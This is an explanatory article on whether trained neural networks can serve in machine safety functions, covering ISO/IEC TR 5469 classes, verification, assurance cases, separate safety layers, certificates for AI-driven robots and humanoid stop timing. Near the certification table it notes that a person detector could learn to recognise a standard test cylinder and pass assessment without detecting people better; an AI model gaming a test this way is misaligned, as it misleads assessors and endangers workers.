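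Using an explanation to show that a network has no such faults is much harder. Suppose researchers find a pattern that responds to wheels, and suppressing it lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.40. The pattern matters, but 0.40 is still above the threshold of 0.1, so the robot would stop anyway. Something the researchers haven't explained also contributes to the score. TR 5469 warns that understanding the middle layers of a network cannot justify its behaviour by itself, since unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate the explanation. An explanation can also be clear and coherent but wrong.

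Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the network really does, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. A safety function requires a very high standard of both. A set of readable rules that matches the detector's decisions on 999 of 1,000 pictures is still wrong about one picture in 1,000, while the detector may miss only about one person in 10 million to stay within PL d.

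### Could a fully explained network count as ordinary software?

Under TR 5469, developers could in theory treat a model as Class I, the class for which existing safety standards suffice, if its behaviour became completely explainable to people. The report describes this as generally harder than the other approach, which is to examine how developers built the system. It also describes sufficient explanation as impractical at present for every Class II system, such as the warehouse robot's network.

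The speed network with one ReLU would pass. Its complete explanation is "the speed equals the distance, up to 1 m/s", which a reviewer can compare with the requirement. Larger networks also consist of such rules, one for each combination of active ReLUs, but nobody could read all the rules of a network with 300 ReLUs. A simpler model doesn't necessarily help. TR 5469 notes that even decision trees, which people usually consider easy to follow, soon become too complex to understand in real applications.

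Verification can prove that a short explanation of a network is faithful. One set of competition problems concerns a network with 203,000 parameters that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers approximated it with simple linear formulas, each valid in its own region, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a stated margin of the formula. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In the regions with proofs, an assessor could read the formula instead of the parameters and know that the error stays within the margin. The network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings.

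Nobody has a comparable result for a person detector, and large models are even further from one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the verifier CORA to language models, but also describes verifiers for large networks as usually incomplete. Researchers could therefore have a correct explanation of a large model and still be unable to prove it.

If they did succeed, the factory might no longer need the network. TR 5469 mentions that engineers sometimes extract knowledge from a model and rewrite it as traditional software. A program that stopped for the same people as the detector would be the better choice for a safety function because reviewers could read it. If the program performed worse, the explanation must have left something out. In either case, reviewers would still need a written definition of a person to compare the rules with.

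### Proofs written by AI

AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and received no penalties. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a more cautious method, in which language models write the rules for calculating bounds, like the rule with α above, and a conventional solver then proves that each rule is sound in every case.

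An assessor doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof if a small, well-understood program can check it. Few verifiers provide such proofs today, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal for the competition. AI may also find better ways to split a problem or tighten the bounds. Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on the networks developers build, as the progress on ACAS Xu shows. It is reasonable to expect proofs about larger networks and wider ranges of inputs.

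*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether they could write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language, and current models should do better. But this kind of help depends on having a finished specification, which every task provided. A proof checker can confirm that a detector meets a definition of "person", but not that the definition includes someone in a fire protection suit.

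AI could also help write the definition, perhaps by producing a three-dimensional model of the human body, with limits for height, posture, clothing and lighting, and a model of the camera. A proof covering every picture these models can generate would be far better evidence than robustness around 100,000 photographs. The engineers would still have to show that real pictures resemble the generated ones, but a reviewer could check the list of postures for omissions, such as sitting in a wheelchair.

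## What do the standards for AI in safety functions offer instead?

An assessor might have test results for the person detector, robustness proofs for some of its pictures and a list of its training data, but ISO 13849-1 has no rule for deciding whether this evidence is enough. TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, offers a scheme for sorting AI components and a procedure for setting acceptance criteria. Ladkin notes that a technical report contains no binding requirements, though courts and other outside organisations may still treat one as a guide to professional practice.

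### Technology classes and usage levels

The scheme in TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition reproduces, has two scales. One is the technology class, which depends on what developers can demonstrate about a component. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover it only partly, but developers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known methods achieve that reduction.

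The usage level describes where the AI is used and how much depends on it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network stops the robot for people |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network tells a technician that the camera lens is dirty |
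| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding assistant writes part of the stop program |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that can't | A coding assistant writes the program that reports a dirty lens |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A network plans the arm's path, which changes how often the robot has to stop for people |
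| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because designers have separated the two | A network on another computer counts finished parts |

Combining the scales gives the scheme's main result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements for that usage level | No adequate methods known |
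| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

TR 5469 states that when it was published in January 2024, "no appropriate set of properties with related methods and techniques" could achieve sufficient risk reduction for Class III. The AI may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but at level D it may also continue learning in operation.

Whether a component is in Class II depends on the methods available, so new research could move an unchanged network out of Class III. It also depends on the necessary risk reduction, so the same detector might be in Class II for a function that needs PL b and in Class III for one that needs PL e.

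### A linear rule, a person detector and a foundation model

Suppose an engineer limits the robot's speed v, in metres per second, according to the distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

v = 0.5d − 0.4.

The arm stands still at 0.8 m, and the engineer took the factor 0.5 from braking tests. TR 5469 counts even a linear function as an AI model, but a reviewer can ask where each number came from. The rule is therefore in Class I at level A1, and the developer can follow ISO 13849-1. If a training program had found the same numbers, the rule could still be treated as Class I under TR 5469, because engineers could analyse and verify the numbers afterwards and the class depends on whether people can check the parameters.

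The person detector is also at level A1, but nobody can check its 3 million parameters this way. The closest example in TR 5469 is the warehouse robot's depth network, which is in Class II. The detector lacks a measurable task like that network's, so its place in Class II is less secure, and it depends heavily on data that the developers chose based on the hazard analysis.

A robot foundation model that has to stop for people would also be at level A1, and probably in Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or Class III. A foundation model is less likely to qualify for Class II because nobody can compare its pretraining data with the hazards of the factory where it is used.

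If a laser scanner stops the arm and the foundation model only moves it, the usage level matters most. In TR 5469, an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act is an example of level C. A model that often swings the arm towards people would do this by causing more stops, and more stops mean more wear. The saw's contactor, for example, had a mean time to dangerous failure of 57 years, which counts as high. Twice as many stops would halve it to 28.5 years, which counts as medium.

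On this reading, a Class III model would be unacceptable even as an ordinary controller. The designer can defend level D by calculating the contactor's wear for a maximum number of stops and having ordinary code shut the robot down after that many stops. The model then can't wear the contactor out faster than the calculation allows.

### How developers derive acceptance criteria

TR 5469 describes a "three-stage realization principle" for components that existing standards don't fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For a neural network, the second stage includes training.

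Developers first choose the properties they want at each stage. They can take these from existing standards, including the ISO 13849 series. They then identify the topics related to each property, the methods that address those topics and the criteria for accepting the results. For the person detector, the outcome might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
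| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring data | The pictures cover the known hazards | Compare the labels with the hazard analysis | At least 200 pictures for each chosen combination of posture, clothing and light |
| Training | Very similar pictures get the same decision | Run a verifier | Proofs for 95% of the pictures of people |
| Producing outputs | The robot stops in time | Stage approaches by different people | No miss in 3,000 approaches |

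The choice of performance measure matters as much as the threshold. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a presentation on TR 5469, lists measures for single pixels, images, image sequences and whole data sets. A detector that misses a person in three frames out of ten may still stop the robot in time. Another may find 99% of people but miss the same worker every time. A measure for sequences is closest to the safety function because it can count late stops.

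Developers also need an overall argument that their criteria agree with a general rule for acceptable risk. Examples are ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. TR 5469 leaves the thresholds to the developers, so two companies could follow the same procedure and one could require 300 approaches while the other requires 30,000.

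### Ladkin's critique

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 starts from too narrow a picture of AI. He reads it as describing an oracle, in which a model contains knowledge about some subject and an algorithm queries it to produce a result, such as a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library, so developers can handle it under existing standards.

Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a network helps steer a machine and adjusts as the machine changes. In the 1990s, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner using only the thrust of its engines. A neural network translated the pilots' usual inputs for pitch, bank and yaw into different thrust for each engine, and it kept learning during the flight. He points out that such a controller issues commands instead of predictions. Its wrong commands can directly cause harm, so nobody could treat it as a harmless library.

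Part of this objection no longer applies. The passage Ladkin quotes separates an algorithm from a model, but the published edition separates a model from its parameters. NASA's controller fits the published distinction, because its layer code resembles a library and its parameters hold what it has learned. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output.

The rest of his objection holds up well. A note in TR 5469 acknowledges that its three-stage diagram leaves out feedback loops, in which an AI system changes the situation it then has to respond to. Vision-language-action models work in such a loop. The scheme also restricts learning in operation to level D, so it excludes controllers like NASA's and doesn't explain how to make them safe.

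Ladkin proposes asking whether questions in a model's subject area have definite answers, whether the model's answers are correct, and whether it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. He calls the last property traceability, by which he does not mean the links between requirements and code. A network that reads medical scans may deal with a vague subject and still be accurate, and it could support its answers by naming the anatomy it has identified. The person detector also deals with a vague subject and may be accurate, but it outputs only a score. Ladkin leaves open how engineers should turn such properties into a level of risk, which he calls "the big question".

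### From guidance to requirements

The successor to TR 5469 is a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to the original IEC proposal, existing general functional safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. BSI, the British standards body, says experts on AI and experts on functional safety are writing the series together. Part 1 will contain requirements, and Part 3 will give examples of how to apply them. The project for Part 1 began in May 2024, and a ballot on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

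Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a development tool. The draft now has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. A factory that doesn't use a neural network to stop its robot may still need that appendix if an AI coding assistant writes the stop program.

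Part 1 of TS 22440 is intended for use together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN. One of these is IEC 61508, whose third edition is nearly finished. The draft scope of its Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to Class II software, but that provision doesn't include Class III. According to a note, safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so the computer that runs a foundation model could have a SIL rating even if the model can't.

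These plans leave open whether a trained network can achieve systematic capability (SC). The public descriptions of TS 22440 don't mention SC. IEC's draft of the software part of IEC 61508 has an informative annex on the properties that give software elements SC. A developer might try to meet the annex for a Class II network with the help of TS 22440, but would still need rules for what counts as SC 1 or SC 2 when nobody can review the parameters.

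If TS 22440 appears after the third edition of IEC 61508, the new edition will also, for a time, refer developers of Class II software to unpublished requirements. The final vote on the new Part 1, which according to IEC distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the SC an element achieves, closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's project entry shows that the final text of the software part reached the approval stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

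For machinery, the technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) explains how to consider the hazards of machine learning in a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general risk standard. It covers only AI designed to act within specified limits, such as a network that chooses a robot's path inside a fixed area and below a fixed speed. The report can help a builder assess the dangers a foundation model adds to a machine, but a risk assessment doesn't show that a network is fit to protect people from those dangers.

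In the United States, the trade association AMT published *Functional Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Machinery Applications* (2020), which gives guidance on AI as a means of protection. It is partly meant to improve communication between safety engineers, who know the machine's hazards, and data scientists, who may know little about the machine. This communication matters in the wheelchair problem because the person who counts the pictures may never have visited the factory.

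### An assurance case for the person detector

TR 5469 suggests an assurance case as one way to present the overall argument. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Adler and Kläs of the Fraunhofer institute IESE explain the structure in an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The top-level claim, such as "the product is safe", depends on narrower claims, for instance that the electrical hazard is under control, which may in turn depend on the power cable being undamaged. The developer keeps breaking claims down until evidence can support each one directly, and writes down the assumptions behind every step.

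AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this structure to machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope of the argument, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developers produce evidence and a matching part of the argument.

For the person detector, the top claim might be: "In this factory, the robot stops for people closer than 2.0 m, with fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour." A shortened argument could look like this:

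| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hardware and ordinary code are good enough for PL d | Failure rate calculation, code review, tests | The camera stays within its temperature limits |
| The requirement for the network is correct | Risk assessment, count of people passing the robot | Ten people an hour approach the robot |
| The pictures represent the people who come near | Data specification, checked labels | The hazard analysis left nobody out |
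| The network misses fewer than one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | The staged approaches resemble real ones |
| The results stay valid in use | Monitoring of light and camera position, new tests after changes | Staff report new work clothes and equipment |

The last column is useful even to someone who doubts the conclusion. A worker who uses a wheelchair can read it and object to the assumption about the hazard analysis, and a camera on the door can show whether the figure of ten people an hour is still right. Adler and Kläs see such monitoring as a major benefit, because it can reveal weaknesses in the argument while the machine is running.

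The weakest step in the argument is from the supporting claims to the number in the top claim. At ten approaches an hour, one miss in 1,000 is still 10,000 times too many for PL d. The test evidence doesn't support that factor of 10,000, so the other claims would have to account for it. Checked labels and a good data specification make misses less likely, but nobody knows whether by a factor of 2 or 2,000. KAN's article acknowledges that AMLAS doesn't define "sufficiently safe" for an AI system.

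More tests would narrow the gap, but doubts about the assumptions would remain. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the staged approaches resemble real ones. If they're wrong, the detector may miss one person in 100, or one every ten hours. That possibility alone adds

0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ failures an hour

to the expected rate, which is 1,000 times the limit for PL d. To bring this contribution below the limit, the engineers would have to be more than 99.999% sure of their assumption.

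As far as the arithmetic goes, no ordinary safety function would pass this test either. The laser scanner's limit assumes that people walk, and its PFH includes no allowance for the chance that someone runs. But when someone runs, the scanner still triggers a stop, though too late to prevent every collision. If the assumption about the staged approaches is wrong, the network may not react at all, and nobody can predict which people it would miss.

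### What level could a network reach?

Adler and Kläs describe a proposal from the ExamAI research project that separates two lines of argument. One aims to show that the developers chose the most effective safety measures and carried them out as well as practicable. The other provides quantitative evidence that the resulting risk is low enough. The person detector's developers might succeed with the first and still fail with the second. Keeping the two apart prevents the developers from presenting hard work as proof of a low failure rate.

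Researchers have also built a model that suggests which SIL a design can reach. Experts list requirements such as explainability, robustness and the quality of test data, and rate how fully a system must meet each of them at each SIL. A small neural network stores these ratings. Each of its weights is

w = c × v × f,

where v is the experts' rating, f is the importance they give the requirement and c is a constant. A developer then enters ratings for a new system, including its architecture and type of AI, and the network finds the SIL with the most similar profile. If its two measures of similarity disagree, the result is inconclusive.

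Anyone can recover the experts' ratings from the model's weights, which makes the model easy to check but also means that its result is no better than those ratings. The formula uses no accident or test records, so a result of "SIL 2" means that the design resembles what experts expect of SIL 2. It does not directly measure how often the design fails. A developer could use the model to find missing documents before an assessment, but an assessor shouldn't accept its result as evidence of a failure rate.

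Railway engineers have been more cautious. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) proposes dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own requirement, training pictures and tests. For the factory, one set might be "person kneeling in dim light, partly hidden by a pallet". Developers could then use explanation methods to find the parts of the network that help meet each requirement.

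This would fill some of the gaps in the traceability table. An assessor could trace SW-1 to a requirement about kneeling people, and then to the relevant pictures and test results. The final link, to parts of the network, would be only as reliable as the explanation methods.

They estimate that such measures, together with good training data, could bring a single component to roughly "basic integrity", the railway grade below SIL 1, or perhaps to an initial safety integrity level. PL d corresponds to SIL 2. For higher levels, they rely on the system's architecture, for example pairing a network with a conventional component that checks its output, or comparing the network's results with a map.

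### Should a network perform the safety function at all?

Some engineers would keep learned models out of safety functions, and TR 5469 mentions that some international standards expressly forbid AI there. In a factory, the case for excluding them is strong because the alternative, a laser scanner, loses a known and modest amount of production. If the scanner stops the robot for pallets 20 times a day, for 30 seconds each time, the factory loses ten minutes of production a day. A manager can weigh that loss against the cost of wider aisles, but nobody can put a comparable figure on the risk that a network will miss someone in unusual clothes.

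The factory could still use the person detector alongside the scanner, as long as the detector can add stops but not cancel them. TR 5469 allows this at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure isn't critical. For example, the detector might stop the robot for a hand reaching over the scanner's beam, but the robot would still stop for every pallet.

Excluding neural networks is harder to defend where conventional sensors are inadequate. A driverless train has to recognise obstacles on an open track, and no fence or scanner protects the whole route. The usual alternative is a human driver, but Thomas and Conrad cite research in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. If a network could avoid 60%, banning it because of its untraceable parameters would lead to more deaths.

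Engineers who favour assurance cases want to decide each such case on its evidence. They can point out that a fixed list of techniques is only as good as the experience behind it, and that no industry has decades of experience with neural networks in safety functions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers following the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 begin with a safety argument and derive requirements from sources such as the hazard analysis, the range of possible inputs and weaknesses that appear in operation. Thomas and Conrad likewise recommend writing the argument alongside the design, so that developers can still change the design if they find a gap in the argument.

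They also describe an aviation proposal that would replace detailed objectives with arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond its intended behaviour causes no unacceptable harm. An engineer can argue this for a spare function in ordinary code by showing that nothing calls it, but can't make the same argument for a foundation model's unneeded abilities, such as folding laundry.

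The flexibility of assurance cases is also their main danger. The company seeking approval usually writes the argument and can choose evidence that looks good. An assessor can cite a clause in a standard if a code review is missing, but has only a professional opinion to rely on when objecting that 3,000 approaches are too few, at least until TS 22440 or a similar document sets minimum values.

A third group would set the integrity level as they would for any black box. The risk assessment determines how dependable the safety function must be, whatever technology it uses, and the developer has to demonstrate that the function meets this requirement. The advantage is that the same requirement applies to everyone. A worker's injury is just as serious whether a wrong constant or a wrong parameter kept the robot moving, and a company can't lower the target by arguing that networks are difficult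 to analyse.

Railway experts still disagree widely about the target. Thomas and Conrad report proposals from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for different driving functions. A simple estimate of one human error per 1,000 hours would set a demanding standard for the network, while the finding about drivers and obstacles suggests a much lower one. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. About 300 demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, so a developer could test it in days.

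A 1% chance of a miss would be far too high for the unfenced robot, where ten approaches an hour would lead to a miss every ten hours on average. Behind a fence that people pass only once in 1,000 hours, the same chance gives 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, which is at the upper limit of PL b. A black-box test is practical at that level, and the assurance case no longer has to justify a factor of 10,000 without test evidence. It does have to show that the 300 people in the test resemble those who get past the fence. IEC 61508 would also require systematic capability, which a count of successful stops can't establish.

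## What do certificates for AI-driven machines cover today?

Keeping the network out of the safety function avoids most of these difficulties. In the usual design for an AI-driven robot, the learned model only generates proposed movements. A separate layer of conventional sensors and code limits the robot's speed, force and position, or stops it, and this layer has its own performance level. An assessor can certify the layer without examining the model, so the robot's certificate can be sound even though it doesn't cover the AI.

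### How a separate safety layer works

Suppose the factory lets a vision-language-action model (VLA) drive the arm but keeps the laser scanner and the short program that stops the robot at 2.0 m. The scanner, the program and the switches that cut the motors' power carry out the safety function, and none of them uses the model's output. If the model swings the arm towards a person, the scanner triggers a stop, just as it would if a programmer's mistake had caused the movement. The model therefore needs no systematic capability, and nobody has to trace its parameters to a requirement.

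The stop program can't protect people alone, because the limit of 2.0 m assumes that the arm brakes within 0.58 s. Suppose this is the braking time from 1.5 m/s, and that it grows in proportion to speed. If the model commanded 3 m/s, braking would take 1.16 s, and the limit would have to be

1.6 × (0.10 + 0.02 + 1.16) + 0.88 = 2.93 m.

The safety layer therefore also has to keep the arm below 1.5 m/s. It has to limit the load too, because picking up something heavy could lengthen the braking time. If the model could violate an assumption in the calculation, a conventional safety function has to enforce that assumption.

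The manufacturer also has to show that the model can't interfere with the layer. The model must not be able to cancel a stop, reset the robot after one or change the limits. If the model and the stop program share a computer, the model could use up memory or processor time that the program needs, or crash the computer. If they share a power supply, its failure could disable both. Showing that the model can't interfere is easiest when it and the layer share nothing except the arm.

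Chip makers now sell hardware that separates safety functions from AI. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor robot computer has a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI. One version of the operating software also runs AI and safety programs in separate virtual machines. The company rates the island as capable of SIL 3 and says it developed the chip's safety-related circuits to SC 3. Those ratings don't cover a neural network running on the chip.

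### Correcting the model instead of stopping it

A robot that stops whenever something is in the way gets little done, so some researchers use a safety filter, which changes the model's command as little as possible to keep the robot safe. One common type relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter accepts a command only if

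dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin.

If the arm has to stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle at distance d, then h = d − 0.5. An arm that moves straight at the obstacle at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1.0 m/s from 1 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.6 m. If the model outputs 1.5 m/s at 1 m, the filter sends 1.0 m/s to the motors. The arm slows as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.5 m, provided that d is correct and the motors follow the commands.

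Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested such a filter with two VLAs on a real arm, with obstacles in its path. They point out that a correction can push the arm into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the model has not learned how to finish the task. They therefore trained the models on demonstrations that reached the goal by different paths. The share of trials in which the arm finished the task without a collision rose from 0% for ordinary models to as much as 90% for models trained this way. This also matters for safety in a factory, because operators are tempted to switch off a filter that keeps leaving the robot stuck.

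The filter's calculation is ordinary code that a reviewer can check, but its obstacle data come from a vision-language model that processes colour and depth images. If that model fails to detect a hand, the filter won't keep the arm away from it, even when the filter is working correctly. The vision-language model is therefore part of the safety function, even though the network that moves the arm is not.

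*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi in which Fraunhofer IKS combined several kinds of runtime check. A simulated arm had learned by trial and error to move a cube while a worker entered its workspace. The engineers wrapped the learned planner in an "AI Safety Envelope" and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each check raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have operated safely without it. Even 10,000 scenarios without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 go wrong, and only for workers who behave like the simulated one.

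### Which products have certificates?

*Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (Robotics 24/7, February 2026) reports that the MR-1 robot arm is certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The manufacturer says that SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the certificate and that all 47 of the arm's safety functions reach PL d. The article relies on the company's statements and quotes neither the certificate nor the assessor.

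The arm has a reach of 900 mm and a top speed of 10 m/s, so at full speed it could cross its whole reach in 0.09 s. It has to slow down well before anyone comes close. To do this, it uses what the company calls "range-based object detection". Judging by the name, this measures distances, as a laser scanner does, and doesn't need to recognise people. But the company also credits "proprietary physical AI" for the robot's performance, and it's unclear from the report whether the detection uses a trained network.

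If the AI only plans movements, the MR-1 is a fast robot with a good conventional safety layer. If a neural network decides whether somebody is near, SGS Fimko has accepted a network in a safety function at PL d, although the standards have no settled method for doing so. To find out which is the case, a buyer could ask for the certificate's scope, the list of safety functions, and a statement of whether any part of those functions contains trained parameters. The buyer would still have to assess the finished installation, because ISO 10218-1 covers only the robot.

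Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building a human detection system on NVIDIA's computer and safety software. In June 2026, *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2026) reported that the system had not yet received final third-party certification. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was then inspecting NVIDIA's computer and software for "certification readiness", a step before certification.

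Agility will first have NVIDIA's laboratory inspect Digit. According to NVIDIA, the laboratory checks whether customers have integrated its products correctly and then issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to an independent agency for the final certificate. An American accreditation board has approved the laboratory, and the head of ANSI, the US standards institute, says the approval confirms its impartiality. But NVIDIA profits when its customers' products reach the market, so a buyer should check which certificate a supplier is offering.

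In a forklift example from NVIDIA, a neural network's output helps determine when a safety system is muted. Autonomous forklifts often crawl or stop inside a lorry trailer because their sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles. NVIDIA's design adds cameras on the building and a network that tracks people. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody in the loading area, a program on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system. The program turns the system back on when someone walks in, or when a monitor detects that a camera is blocked or the light has changed.

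The muting program is conventional and runs on isolated hardware, but it can only be as reliable as the network that detects whether the area is empty. Suppose workers enter the area ten times a day while the forklift's protection is muted, and the cameras miss one entry in 1,000. The protection would then be off with a person nearby once every 100 days (2,400 hours), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is more than 400 times the upper limit of PL d. Because the network can cancel the protection, it needs the same evidence as the protection itself. NVIDIA says TÜV Rheinland inspected this "safety concept", a description of how the system should achieve safety, but mentions no certificate for a finished system.

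| Product | What an outside body examined | Level | Is a network inside the safety function? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mantis MR-1 | The robot arm, by SGS Fimko (the company's account) | PL d | Not stated |
| Agility's human detection for Digit | Final certification still to come in June 2026 | None yet | Probably |
| NVIDIA's trailer loading example | The safety concept, by TÜV Rheinland (NVIDIA's account) | None stated | Yes |
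| NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer | Readiness for certification, by TÜV Rheinland, still under way in June 2026 | Safety island "SIL 3 capable" (NVIDIA's account) | No, though customers can run one on it |

None of these accounts shows that an assessor has given a performance level to a trained person detector. An assessor would need new tests to do so. Locherer and colleagues note that assessors may check a conventional sensor with a standard target such as a black cylinder. A network could learn to recognise the cylinder and then pass without being any better at detecting people. The researchers suggest that certification bodies build their own representative data sets and keep them secret from developers.

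### Can two networks back each other up?

Designers usually reach PL d with two channels that check each other, but two neural networks used this way can still fall short. Suppose each of two person detectors misses one approach in 1,000, and the robot stops if either sees the person. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million approaches. At ten approaches an hour, that is 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, ten times the limit for PL d.

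Independence is also unlikely. Suppose 1% of approaches are hard, perhaps because the person is kneeling in dim light. Each network misses 10% of the hard approaches and none of the others, so each still misses one in 1,000 overall. The chance that both miss is now

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times the figure for independent misses. The networks in this example share no data or code. They only find the same situations difficult. In general, if θ is the chance of a miss in a given situation, the average chance of a double miss is

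E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

so it grows with the variation in difficulty from one situation to the next. Networks that learned from similar data may do worse still. In the extreme case, the second misses exactly the people the first one misses and adds nothing.

Hardware engineers have a standard allowance for failures that affect both parts of a redundant pair. A Siemens calculation for an emergency stop, for example, assumes that 10% of failures do. The designers can use that figure because the pair has passed a checklist of protections against shared causes such as overheating. No checklist exists that would justify 10%, or any other figure, for two neural networks. A developer could measure how often both networks fail by running them on the same approaches, but showing that they fail together less than once in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without a joint failure.

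Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype with two identical low-cost computers. Each one processes camera images, can stop the robot, and monitors the other for signs of failure. They describe the design as a practical path toward Category 3 and PL d, under the assumption that only one fault occurs at a time. It is a sensible way to handle a computer that crashes or responds too late. But if both computers run the same network, both will miss a person the network doesn't recognise, and the monitoring won't detect the error because neither computer has failed.

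The prototype's stopping rule is more encouraging, although it appears to have a mistake in it. A language model helped to draft the rule from ISO 13849-1. The robot may keep moving while its distance from the person is at least

v × T + 1.5b,

where v is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, T the time the system needs to react, and b the robot's braking distance. The rule seems to forget that the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Take an arm that moves at 1 m/s towards someone walking at 1.6 m/s, reacts in 0.12 s and brakes evenly over 0.58 s. Its braking distance is 0.29 m, so the rule asks for 2.6 × 0.12 + 1.5 × 0.29 = 0.75 m. In the 0.70 s before the arm stands still, the person covers 1.12 m and the arm 0.41 m, which makes 1.53 m. A reviewer can find this on paper because the rule consists of a few symbols with known meanings. The same error inside a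 network's parameters would have no line for a reviewer to read.

Two channels that work on different physical principles are a better choice. For example, dim light doesn't affect a laser scanner, but pairing one with the camera would make the machine stop for pallets again.

### When switching off the power is dangerous

A separate safety layer needs a way to stop the machine that doesn't depend on the model. This is easy for most machines, because a robot arm that loses power brakes and stays where it is, but a walking robot falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), which studies how much of a humanoid's safety function existing standards can rate.

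A small humanoid, the Unitree G1, carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a work cell measuring 3 m by 1.5 m. A light curtain guards the open side. If someone walks through it or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot. A program on the robot's own computer receives the message and commands the walking software to make the robot stand still. The robot stays powered throughout because it has to keep its balance.

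For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite the Siemens calculation for an emergency stop on ordinary machinery. Detection contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures an hour, the safety controller 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, and the two contactors that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is well within PL e. Nobody has yet calculated the equivalent figures for the light curtain and controller in the humanoid's cell, though established methods would allow it. Nobody can calculate a figure for the last part of the chain, because the walking software that has replaced the contactors has no known failure rate or diagnostic coverage. Without that figure, it is impossible to calculate a total or determine a performance level for the whole function.

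The timing shows how much of the stop lies beyond the rated part:

| Stage | Time | Can established methods rate it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Yes |
| The safety controller decides | 15 to 40 ms | Yes |
| The wireless message travels | 30 to 39 ms (192 ms at most before a timeout) | Yes |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5 to 20 ms | No |
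| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms | No |

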